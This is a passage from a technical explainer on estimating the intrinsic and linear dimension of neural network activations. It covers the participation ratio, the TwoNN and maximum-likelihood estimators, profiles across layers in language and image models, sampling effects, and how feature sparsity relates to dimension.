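In a real layer, the activations usually vary at least a little along every axis, so researchers ask how many axes account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. This gives a list of variances, λ₁, λ₂, …, λₘ, in decreasing order. One measure of linear dimension is the number of components that together account for 99% of the total variance. Another is the participation ratio,

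PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₘ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₘ²).

If a set of activations varies equally along ten axes and not at all along the others, its participation ratio is 10. If it varies along three axes with variances of 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5. When many axes have a little variance each, the participation ratio can be much smaller than the number of components needed to reach 99% of the variance. For example, if one axis has a variance of 100 and another thousand have 0.1 each, the participation ratio is about 4, but it takes 981 components to reach 99%.

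The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of independent ways to move within it. We can define it by how the share of the set within a small distance *r* of one of its points grows with *r*. That share is proportional to *r* for a curve, *r*² for a surface, and *r*^*d* for a set of intrinsic dimension *d*.

The table compares these quantities for four sets in a layer 4,096 dimensions wide.

| Set | Intrinsic dimension | Straight axes needed | Participation ratio |
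|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line segment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Curve that winds through 100 axes | 1 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 100 random points | 0 | 99 | about 97 |

As the winding curve circles once in the first pair of axes, it circles twice in the second pair, three times in the third and so on. The second circle is half the size of the first, the third is a third the size of the first, and the rest follow the same pattern. One number fixes a position on the curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The curve needs 100 axes, but the later circles are so small that 55 components account for 99% of the variance. If all the circles were the same size, the participation ratio would be 100. A curve can therefore have almost any linear dimension up to the number of axes in the layer.

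Every recorded set of activations has intrinsic dimension 0 because it is finite, so a small enough ball around any point contains no others. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that for a language model this would remain true with unlimited data. The model's vocabulary is finite, so one could number all possible prompts in an endless list, and any set of points that can be listed this way has dimension 0. An estimate of 20, for example, must therefore describe a smooth set that the points resemble at a particular scale.

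### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

The most common method, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Facco and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). It has four steps:

1. For each activation vector, find the distance *r*₁ to the nearest other vector and the distance *r*₂ to the second nearest.
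2. Divide *r*₂ by *r*₁ to get a ratio ρ, which is at least 1.
3. Average the natural logarithms of all the ratios.
4. Divide 1 by that average.

For example, the logarithms of the ratios 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1 average 0.254, which gives an estimated dimension of 3.9. Real estimates use hundreds or thousands of ratios.

To see why this works, suppose the set is nearly flat around a point and the other points are evenly spread there. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches to the second nearest. The volume of a *d*-dimensional ball is proportional to its radius to the power *d*, so the chance that *r*₁ is less than half of *r*₂ is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a surface and 1/2^*d* in general. The chance that the ratio ρ = *r*₂/*r*₁ is greater than any number *x* above 1 is likewise *x*^(−*d*), so ln ρ averages 1/*d*. The median ratio is 2 on a line and 1.41 on a surface,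 but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) describes another version, which fits a line using *F*, the share of ratios no larger than a given ρ. Plotting −ln(1 − *F*) against ln ρ should give a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the estimate.

TwoNN assumes that the points are independent samples from a set with the same dimension everywhere, and that their density is constant from each point to its second-nearest neighbour. The density can vary across the set, and Facco and colleagues used only two neighbours to reduce the effect of this variation. They tested the method on sets with uneven density and curvature, up to dimension 20.

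The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, uses more neighbours. For a point whose *q* nearest neighbours are at distances *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*_*q*, the estimate is

*d* = (*q* − 1) / Σ ln(*r*_*q*/*r*ᵢ), summing over the *q* − 1 closer neighbours.

Each closer neighbour is again equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius *r*_*q*, so the fraction *u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ/*r*_*q* has probability density *d* *u*ᵢ^(*d* − 1). The logarithm of the joint density for the closer neighbours is (*q* − 1) ln *d* + (*d* − 1) Σ ln *u*ᵢ, and the formula gives the value of *d* that maximises it. Researchers then average over all the points. Using more neighbours makes the estimate for each point less noisy, but the density of points has to be constant, and the set nearly flat, over a larger region.

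*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours. Its estimator, Gride, can compare the distances from a point to its 32nd and 64th neighbours, for instance. On average, the ball reaching the 32nd neighbour has half the volume of the one reaching the 64th, and the ratio of the two distances again depends on *d*. Using more distant neighbours makes the estimate less sensitive to noise, and repeating it at different distances shows whether the dimension depends on scale.

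### Rise and fall across layers

Early measurements on image networks gave dimensions far below the width. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated a dimension of 19 for the 512 numbers that a ResNet produces for an image. They then trained another network to compress the 512 numbers into 19. This preserved most, but not all, of the useful information, as accuracy on a test with 100 kinds of image fell from 83.4% to 77.0%.

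In 2019 Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the activations in all the layers of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet image networks. They used 500 images from each of the seven largest categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to do better on new images. Layers in the middle of VGG-16 had roughly 400,000 to 800,000 numbers. A linear measure would have been inadequate for layers this large, because it can find at most 499 dimensions in 500 vectors.

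In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found that the dimension also rises to a first peak and then falls in transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. The activations represented the meaning of the data best at the low point just after this peak.

The most detailed study of language models is Cheng, Doimo and colleagues' *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024). They ran 20-word passages from three collections of text through five models, each with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. They recorded the vector for the last token, the only one that can contain information about the whole passage, and applied Gride to sets of 10,000 of these vectors. The estimated dimensions were in the tens. They peaked between about layers 7 and 20 in four of the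 models, and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth, OPT. A second, usually smaller peak came near the last layer.

Two controls suggest that the main peak reflects something the models had learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the text, the dimension stayed low in every layer. The peak was also absent early in training and grew as training continued. Near the peak, small classifiers that used the activations became worse at identifying which words a sentence contained and performed best at detecting swapped words and implausible sentences.

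Models that predicted text better tended to reach the peak in an earlier layer. The rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and prediction error was 0.65. This is suggestive, but it comes from only 15 combinations of model and text, with each model appearing three times.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) confirms the general pattern in six smaller models. It measured them on Wikipedia text, using the vectors for all tokens instead of only the last, with about 1,800 vectors per estimate.

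| Model | Width | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood | Last layer, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The widest models are 2.7 times as wide as the narrowest, but the TwoNN peaks differ by only about 15%. The agreement is impressive, though any bias from the small samples would affect all six models similarly. The maximum-likelihood peaks are up to 40% higher than the TwoNN peaks for the same activations, so the estimates here depend more on the estimator than on the model.

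In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a peak in intrinsic dimension in all six models they tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. They then compared sentences that differ in a single repeated word. Some string clauses together with "and" ("the blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting…"), and others nest them with "that". From around the peak onwards, activations for the nested sentences had a higher dimension in every model.

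The maximum dimension also mostly increased with input length, from lowest for sentences of 8 to 13 words to highest for 100-word passages. Length may not be the cause, because the datasets also differed in other ways. When Cheng and colleagues lengthened their passages to 128 tokens for two models, the results were very similar.

### Intrinsic and linear dimension in text

A language model's activations can have an intrinsic dimension in the tens and a linear dimension in the thousands. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both on artificial text. They wrote a 17-word sentence template with 12 slots, such as a nationality, a job and a colour, and 50 possible words for each slot. In one dataset they filled each slot independently. In others they chose the words for neighbouring slots together, in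 groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices per sentence.

One study of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and linear dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. Linear dimension grew in proportion to the layer's width, but intrinsic dimension levelled off in the tens. Both were higher for datasets with more independent choices.

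Shuffling the words of each sentence reduced intrinsic dimension to a narrow, low range and raised linear dimension. Linear dimension also closely followed how well the file-compression program gzip could shrink a dataset, with rank correlations of 0.86 or more in seven of the nine models. The correlations for intrinsic dimension were close to zero in most models and −0.36 in Llama. Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the superficial variety of the text, and that intrinsic dimension reflects how its parts combine into meanings.

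The experiment is stronger evidence for the contrast than for this explanation. Shuffled text is unlike anything in the models' training data, so the collapse could come from unfamiliarity as well as from lost meaning. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't equal the number of choices in a sentence. In the trained models, going from three independent choices to 12 added nine choices but about 25 dimensions. There is no reason to expect one dimension per choice, because each slot is filled from 50 separate words, not a continuous range of values.

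### Scale and sample

Neighbour-based estimates of dimension depend on how far away the neighbours are. If 10,000 points are scattered over a flat ribbon 1 unit wide and a million units long, neighbouring points are typically about 100 units apart along its length. They look like points on a line, so the estimate will be close to 1 although the ribbon is two-dimensional. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) uses stretching of this kind to explain why the measured dimension can rise with depth when the true dimension does not.

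Noise, by contrast, can raise the estimated dimension. If points on a line are 1 unit apart and have random errors of 0.01 in every direction, the errors hardly matter. But if extra points reduce the spacing to 0.0001, each point's nearest neighbours lie in all directions and the estimate approaches the full width of the layer. Collecting more data can therefore make the estimate worse, unless farther neighbours are also considered.

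Cheng and colleagues plotted the estimated dimension against the scale and chose a range where it was nearly level, typically around the 32nd neighbour. Halving or doubling the scale changed the estimates very little. This is good evidence that the shape of their profiles does not depend on one arbitrary setting, but a level range could still reflect an accidental feature of the sample.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares the vectors that the model Qwen3-8B produced for 10,000 occurrences of nouns and 10,000 of prepositions in context. The noun vectors had a much higher dimension in nearly every layer, but they came from over 2,600 different words, while the preposition vectors came from only about 43. When both sets contained 25 different words with 400 examples of each, the preposition vectors had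 the higher dimension.

A word's vectors in different contexts tend to cluster together, so what the estimator measures depends on how many examples of each word there are. The estimates used neighbours up to the 128th nearest. With 400 examples per word, all of those neighbours can come from the same word, and the estimate then reflects how that word's vector changes with context. With about four examples per noun, most of the neighbours must come from other nouns, so the estimate reflects how nouns differ from each other. The first comparison used about four examples per noun but over 200 per preposition, so its two estimates measured different things.

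In a further test, Osman and colleagues kept the sample at 10,000 vectors and varied the number of different nouns from one to 10,000. They predicted that the dimension estimate would start to behave differently when the rank of the farthest neighbour used equalled the number of examples per noun. For example, with 100 examples of each of 100 nouns, the change should start at the 100th neighbour. The prediction held at every scale they tried. Using fewer different nouns gave a higher dimension below this point and a lower one above it.

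The choice of tokens matters for similar reasons. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sequence, while Cheng and colleagues used only the last token's vector. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly explain why they found the richest semantic information at the peak, while Valeriani and colleagues found it in the dip that follows. Mabrok's samples contain many tokens from the same passage. These tokens are not independent and may be each other's nearest neighbours.

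Linear measures depend on the sample too. If activations varied equally and independently along all 4,096 axes, the true participation ratio would be 4,096. The value calculated from 10,000 vectors would be about 2,900, and the value from 1,800 vectors would be about 1,250.

### Underestimation in high dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on 5,000 points scattered evenly through balls of various known dimensions. Both underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew drastically as the true dimension rose. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a higher-dimensional space made little difference, so the error comes from the dimension of the set, not the width of the layer.

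This happens because a high-dimensional set is mostly empty even with thousands of points in it. In a 20-dimensional ball with 10,000 points, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is typically about 63% of the way to the edge. Bringing that neighbour within a tenth of the radius would take on the order of 10²⁰ points. The method assumes that density is constant in a small region around each point, but a region must be large to contain two neighbours. Half of the points also lie in the outer 3.4% of the radius, where they have few neighbours on the side facing the edge.

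Researchers often respond that the estimates are lower bounds and that comparisons between layers remain valid. Such comparisons require the error to be similar in every layer, which Schulte and Rügamer argue is impossible.

### Can dimension rise from one layer to the next?

Their argument relies on the fact that most layers cannot stretch distances by more than some fixed factor *L*. All the points within a small distance *r* of an activation vector therefore end up within *Lr* of its new position. If the share of points within *r* was proportional to *r*^*d* before the layer, the share within *Lr* afterwards is at least as large. Multiplying the distance by a constant does not change the exponent, so the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. The estimates do rise, even for images of a single category, so they cannot be accurate measurements of the true dimension.

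This is a strong objection for image networks, where each layer's activations depend only on those of the layer before. It applies less directly to the last token of a prompt, because attention makes that token's vector depend on earlier tokens as well as on its own vector in the previous layer. If every prompt ended with a full stop, all the last-token vectors would be identical at the start of the network and would differ in later layers. But Schulte and Rügamer also show that the true dimension for text is 0 in every layer, so the estimates still can't be read literally.

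The theorem applies in the limit as distances shrink to zero, but the estimators use neighbours a finite distance away. A layer that widened the million-unit ribbon would raise the estimated dimension from 1 to 2 without adding a dimension. The rise may therefore be a real change in the geometry at the scale of the data, but not in the intrinsic dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer studied three language models to find out why the estimated dimension rises. The width was the same in every layer, and the average angle between vectors hardly changed, so neither could explain the rise. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. Adding the same amount to each distance moves the ratios between them closer to 1, whereas doubling every distance would leave the ratios unchanged. If the two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, adding 10 to both lowers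 the ratio from 1.1 to 1.05, which roughly doubles the estimated dimension.

They also measured how evenly the variance was spread over the principal components, using an entropy that is higher when more components have a substantial share. In both image and language models, this entropy closely tracked the estimated intrinsic dimension across layers. They suggest that the intrinsic dimension estimates mostly reflect this spread of variance.

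That seems to conflict with the finding by Lee and colleagues that shuffling text moves intrinsic and linear dimension in opposite directions. The choice of linear measure may partly explain the conflict. Counting the components needed to reach 99% of the variance gives every counted axis the same weight, whereas an axis with very little variance adds very little to the entropy. Measuring the entropy on shuffled text would help settle the question.

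### Rescaling a layer without changing the network

The distances between a network's activations can sometimes change without changing its output. If the next layer only takes weighted sums, one can stretch the activations along some directions and adjust that layer's weights to compensate. Cain (2026) did this to two small image networks in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. The networks' predictions stayed the same, but activations kept about eight of their ten nearest neighbours, which corresponds to a 72% overlap by Cain's measure.

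A reversible linear change to the activations preserves the number of straight axes and the true intrinsic dimension, but it can change the participation ratio. For example, rescaling the variances 8, 1 and 1 to 1, 1 and 1 raises the ratio from about 1.5 to 3. If a layer varies along all *m* of its axes, stretching or shrinking the right directions can give it any participation ratio above 1 and up to *m*. Estimates of intrinsic dimension based on neighbouring points can also change.

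The residual stream of a transformer can be reparameterised in fewer ways without changing the model's output. Each part of the model normalises the length of the vector before using it, so stretching some directions would generally change the output. Karasan (2026) explains in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that one can still rotate the whole space, although some kinds of normalisation allow only certain rotations. Rotations preserve every distance and every principal variance, so they leave TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimate and the participation ratio unchanged. These measures are therefore well defined for a transformer, but they treat all directions alike, including any that later layers ignore.

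Some popular ways of counting components give different counts when the activations are rotated. Parallel analysis shuffles each entry of the activation vectors separately across inputs and keeps only the components whose variance is greater than in the shuffled data. Suppose a layer has two dimensions with variances of 9 and 1. If these lie along the layer's own axes, shuffling leaves the variances at about 9 and 1, and the method finds no components. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the variance along each axis is 5, so the shuffled data have variances of about 5 and 5, and the method finds one component, with variance 9. When Karasan rotated the activations of five language models, the number of components changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages, although the models' outputs and the principal variances did not change.

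## How sparsity and dimension are related

The rule h = Σ fᵢwᵢ gives the activation vector for one input. It also determines the shape of the whole set of activations, which contains every sum the rule can produce. If few features are active at a time, we can work out the set's dimensions from *n*, *m* and *k*. These results are derived for an idealised layer that follows the rule exactly. Measurements are needed to tell whether trained layers behave the same way, and the evidence on this is much weaker.

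The main assumption, long-standing in this field, is that a typical activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of *k* feature directions, with *k* much smaller than *m*. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) calls this the sparsity hypothesis.

### A union of flat pieces

Suppose a layer has three dimensions and represents five features, at most two of which are active at once. Each feature can take a range of values. If one feature is active, changing its value moves the activation vector along a line through the origin. If two are active, changing their values moves it within a plane. Five features form ten pairs, so the activations lie on ten planes that all pass through the origin.

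A typical point on one of these planes can move in two independent directions, one for each active feature, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. The planes tilt in different directions and together span all three axes, so the linear dimension is 3. Adding a sixth feature to the existing five would add five more planes but leave both dimensions unchanged.

The same reasoning works for any *k* below *m*. Each choice of *k* active features gives one flat piece, which has dimension *k* as long as none of the *k* directions is a linear combination of the others. This is true for almost any set of directions. Two different pieces meet only in a flat set of lower dimension, so a typical point lies on a single piece and a small enough ball around it contains no part of any other. The local dimension is therefore *k*. Together the pieces span the same space as the feature directions, which usually has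 all *m* dimensions. The number of features, *n*, affects only the number of pieces, which is *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!), the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *n*.

For a layer with 1,000 dimensions, this gives the following values.

| Features *n* | Active *k* | Local dimension | Linear dimension | Flat pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 4 × 10⁶¹ |
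| 20,000 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 4 × 10⁶⁷ |
| 10,000 | 40 | 40 | 1,000 | 1 × 10¹¹² |

Increasing the number of features twentyfold changes neither dimension. Doubling the number of active features doubles the local dimension, even though the layer still represents the same concepts.

Real inputs surely differ in how many features they activate, so the pieces have different dimensions. A set made of smooth pieces of several dimensions is called a stratified space, and *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) applies this idea to the vectors that language models produce for text. A single number describes such a set poorly. Schulte and Rügamer note that under one standard definition, a finite union of pieces has the dimension of its highest-dimensional piece. If most sentences activate 20 features and one unusual sentence activates 60, that definition gives the whole set dimension 60, even though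 its dimension near an ordinary sentence is 20.

Some features take more than one number to describe. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) models an activation vector as a sum of a few active features, each with its own small subspace. The local dimension is then the sum of the number of dimensions in which each active feature can vary. Twenty active features that can each vary in two dimensions give a local dimension of 40, the same as forty features that can each vary in one.

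### Why the participation ratio doesn't depend on sparsity

The participation ratio measures how evenly a layer's variance is spread over its principal axes. For independent features, the variance of h along an axis is the sum of the features' contributions. A feature with variance σ² contributes σ² times the squared dot product of its direction with that axis.

Now suppose that all *n* features have the same variance σ² and that their directions, all of length 1, are evenly spread, meaning that their squared dot products add up to the same total on every axis. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call such a set of directions a tight frame, and the three directions at 120 degrees are an example. The squared lengths add up to *n*, so each of the *m* axes has a total of *n*/*m* and a variance of σ²*n*/*m*. All *m* variances are equal, so the participation ratio is exactly *m*.

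Sparsity changes only σ². An on-off feature has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the variance along each axis is about 0.02 if *p* = 0.002 and 2.5 if *p* = 0.5. The participation ratio is 1,000 in both cases, because making features rarer shrinks the cloud of activations by the same factor in every direction, and the ratio does not depend on the cloud's overall size.

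Random directions are slightly uneven, so their ratio is about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)/*m*) for *n* concepts in *m* dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the ratio is about 909 for 10,000 concepts and 952 for 20,000. This doubling raises the ratio by 5%, and the ratio cannot exceed 1,000 however many concepts are added.

Unequal features have a much larger effect. If one feature accounts for 10% of the total variance and the rest is spread evenly over all 1,000 axes, the participation ratio falls from 1,000 to 91, even though the other 9,999 features are still present. Such dominant features are plausible in language models, where some features are very common. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies SAE latents (the entries of an SAE's code) that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and argues that they are often genuine features rather than faults of the method. A low participation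 ratio may therefore mean only that a few features are frequent or strong.

The formula can count features if one applies it to the squared lengths of the feature directions instead of the variances along the axes. Guo and colleagues calculated this kind of ratio in their toy networks. If 3,000 directions have equal length and all the others have length zero, the ratio is 3,000, however narrow the layer is. It can reach *n*, whereas the participation ratio of the activations cannot exceed *m*. But calculating it requires already knowing the feature directions.

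### On-off features

The local dimension was equal to *k* because each active feature could take a range of values. But many concepts, such as French text or a white queen on a chessboard, seem to be either present or absent. If every feature is either 0 or 1, each set of active features produces only one activation vector, because no feature can be slightly more active. The flat pieces shrink to a finite set of isolated points, which has an intrinsic dimension of 0.

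This is true for any number of concepts and any *k*. The linear dimension can still be as high as *m*, so the 10,000-feature layer would have a local dimension of 0 and a linear dimension of 1,000. If some features are on-off and others are graded, only the active graded features add to the local dimension.

In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) propose that the intrinsic dimension of brain activity reflects the latent variables that the activity encodes. This interpretation is natural for graded variables such as an animal's position or the speed of a movement, but activity could also encode many yes-or-no facts without any effect on its intrinsic dimension.

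An estimator applied to these isolated points would still return a dimension well above zero. If 10,000 inputs each have 20 of the 10,000 on-off features active at random, two inputs share on average only *k*²/*n* = 0.04 active features, so they usually differ in 40 features and their squared distance is close to 40. Nearly all the points are therefore about equally far apart, and a point's second-nearest neighbour is only slightly farther away than its nearest. TwoNN gives a high estimate when these two distances are so similar, and by a rough calculation the estimate here is above 100. For this layer the true local dimension is 0, the number of active features is 20, the estimate is over 100, the linear dimension is 1,000 and the number of concepts is 10,000.

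When features are graded, the local dimension counts those that are active and free to vary on one input. The linear dimension measures how many of the layer's dimensions the features span together. None of these dimensions counts concepts, and finding *n* from either the local or the linear dimension requires further information, such as how often each feature is active.

### Active neurons and local dimension

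Neuron sparsity limits the local dimension in a different way. In a ReLU layer, a neuron whose input is below zero outputs zero, and keeps doing so after any small enough change to the input. Only the active neurons can vary near a given activation vector, so if *a* neurons are active, the local dimension is at most *a*.

In the T5 model that Li and colleagues measured, about 90 of the 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer were active on an average input, which caps the local dimension at about 90. This is a proved upper limit, and the true dimension could be far lower. If all 90 neurons responded to a single graded feature, their outputs would rise and fall together and the local dimension would be 1. A layer whose neurons are always active has a cap equal to its full width, however few features are present, so *k* can't be inferred from the cap either.

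Smooth activation functions such as SiLU have no exact zeros, so the cap does not strictly apply to most current models. But a neuron that hardly responds to small changes still contributes little to the local variation. A cap based on active neurons also constrains the residual stream less than the MLP. In the largest Gemma 3 model, it would rule out very little in the stream, because each layer needs almost as many neurons per token as the stream has dimensions.

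The number of active neurons does not limit linear dimension in this way, because different inputs can activate different neurons. Despite its title, *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) measures a linear dimension, the number of principal components needed to reconstruct the activations of an MLP (also called a feed-forward network, or FFN). Middle layers needed more components than early or late ones. This profile across layers hardly depended on the text. Across six collections, five in English and one in Chinese, the lowest correlation between any two profiles was 0.941. If the measure counted the concepts in the text, the profiles would presumably have differed more between a set of everyday-reasoning questions and a Chinese web corpus.

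### Random expansion

Neuroscientists have studied how neuron sparsity relates to dimension in circuits where a small set of cells projects to a much larger one through roughly random connections. The fly's smell circuit and the cerebellum are the standard examples. In a simple version of such a circuit, local dimension and linear dimension can change in opposite directions.

Let 1,000 independent, normally distributed inputs feed 10,000 ReLU neurons. Each neuron takes a random weighted sum of all the inputs and subtracts a threshold, and a higher threshold makes activity sparser. If all the neurons have the same variance, the participation ratio is

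*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*²),

where *c*² is the average squared correlation between two different neurons. This follows directly from the definition, since the squared variances along the principal axes add up to the sum of all the squared covariances. Two neurons with overlapping weights receive correlated inputs, but thresholds weaken that correlation, and high thresholds weaken it more. These are calculated values:

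| Coding level | Active neurons | Local dimension | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 1,000 | just under 1,000 | 5,800 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |

The local dimension can't exceed the 1,000 dimensions of the input, so the number of active neurons limits it only when fewer than about 1,000 are active. Reducing activity from 50% to 1% divides the local dimension by ten but multiplies the participation ratio by six. Whether sparse neurons make a representation "lower-dimensional" therefore depends on which dimension is meant.

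*Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity* (Litwin-Kumar and colleagues, 2017) instead varied the number of inputs that each cell in the large layer receives. The participation ratio was highest with only a few inputs per cell. The best numbers were close to those anatomists have counted, about four for granule cells in the cerebellum and about seven for Kenyon cells in the fly. When each cell has many inputs, cells share more of them, so their activity becomes more correlated and the dimension levels off or falls. Sparse wiring is an advantage mainly when the connections into the large layer stay random, because dense wiring was better when learning could change the connections.

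### Telling inputs apart and generalising

A high linear dimension makes it easier to treat similar inputs differently, but it can make it harder to generalise from one to another. Four coloured shapes show both effects. Each has a value of +1 or −1 for colour (red or blue) and for shape (circle or square), so the four lie at the corners of a flat square. A third axis can hold the product of the two values, which is +1 for red circles and blue squares and −1 for the other two. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes neurons' responses in a space with these three axes. It contrasts a high-dimensional geometry from randomly mixed responses with a low-dimensional one from simple, structured responses.

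With the colour, shape and combination axes all in use, a linear readout can separate the four items into any two groups. It can even separate red circles and blue squares from the rest, which is impossible with only the colour and shape axes. But the third axis can also stop a readout from working on a new shape. Suppose a readout is trained to tell red from blue using only circles. In the two-dimensional version, red and blue circles differ only along the colour axis, so the readout also works on squares. In the three-dimensional version, they differ equally along the colour and combination axes. For squares, the contributions from these two axes cancel, so the readout gives exactly zero for both red and blue and cannot tell them apart.

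Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) found a similar trade-off when they varied neuron sparsity, in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*. Their model neurons received random connections from two sources, such as a stimulus and its context, and a threshold set the fraction of inputs to which each neuron responded. A readout had to respond differently to similar combinations but consistently to noisy versions of the same one. Sparser activity made the first task easier and the second harder. In all the realistic cases they analysed, the best fraction was close to 10%.

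In the random layer with 10,000 neurons, unrelated inputs share fewer active neurons when activity is sparse, which keeps their activity patterns well apart. But sparse activity is also more sensitive to small changes in an input. If the changed input has a correlation of 0.9 with the original, the same kind of calculation shows that 86% of the active neurons stay active at a coding level of 50%, 69% at 10% and 54% at 1%. Sparse activity requires a high threshold, and most active neurons are then just above it, so a small disturbance can switch them off.

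*Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of the fly circuit, makes the same point about the extreme case of one cell per odour. The fly has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, so it could represent at most about 2,000 odours this way, and it would miss an odour whenever that one cell failed to respond. Some overlap between the cells that respond to different odours is also useful, because natural odours are mixtures and similar mixtures often call for the same reaction. The 10% figure does not hold for every task, since tasks whose output should vary smoothly with the input, such as controlling a movement, favour denser activity.

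Random expansion does not include learning in the expanded layer. In *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods*, Farrell (2020) found that ordinary training by gradient descent adjusts the dimension even though this is not an explicit goal of the training. Training raised it to distinguish different objects and lowered it to treat examples of the same object alike, and experiments with the image network VGG suggested that this balance is general. The linear dimension of a trained layer thus depends on its task as well as on what it represents, so two networks with the same concepts could have different dimensions if one has to generalise more broadly.

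### Measured dimensions and active features

For graded features, the derivation predicts that the intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations should equal the number of features active on one input. That number is hard to measure, so researchers usually substitute the number of active latents in an SAE, which they often set themselves. The SAEs in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), for example, have 82,944 latents and keep exactly 64 of them active per token. Mabrok's TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension for six small language models peaked between 19 and 22, about a third of 64.

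This comparison is weak because the numbers come from different models and the 64 was fixed before training. A proper test would take both numbers from the same model, layer and sample of text. Still, there are at least four reasons to expect a gap of this kind.

Active features might not vary independently. If 64 active features fall into 16 groups of four, and the strengths within each group always rise and fall together, the activation can move in only 16 independent directions, so the local dimension is 16. Other kinds of correlation do not lower the local dimension. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) considers groups of mutually exclusive features, with each group in a subspace at right angles to the others. If 10,000 features are divided into 20 groups of 500, with exactly one active in each group, the number of flat pieces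 falls from 4 × 10⁶¹ to about 10⁵⁴, but the local dimension is still 20 and the linear dimension can still be 1,000.

Active features also differ in strength, and the weak ones have little effect on an estimator based on distances. Suppose 20 active features vary by about 1 and another 44 vary by about 0.05. The weak features add about 0.11 to a typical squared variation of 20. The estimate will be near 20 instead of 64 unless the sample is dense enough for neighbours to be very close. This seems to me the most natural explanation, since a network need not use all its features at similar strengths.

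Estimator bias usually works in the same direction, because TwoNN underestimates high dimensions. But the error can go the other way. The derivation applies to points on the same flat piece, and with 4 × 10⁶¹ pieces, two random inputs almost never share one. Neighbour distances then depend mostly on how far apart the pieces are, which is why the on-off example produced an estimate above 100.

Real inputs are less scattered than random combinations of features. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) relies on local sparsity, meaning that inputs with nearby activation vectors mostly have the same active SAE latents. The latents active anywhere in a neighbourhood are then a small part of the dictionary. Where this holds, the SAE's reconstructions in the neighbourhood can span at most as many dimensions as there are latents in this combined set. This number is between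 *k* and *n*, and a dimension estimate based on neighbours could reflect it more than *k*.

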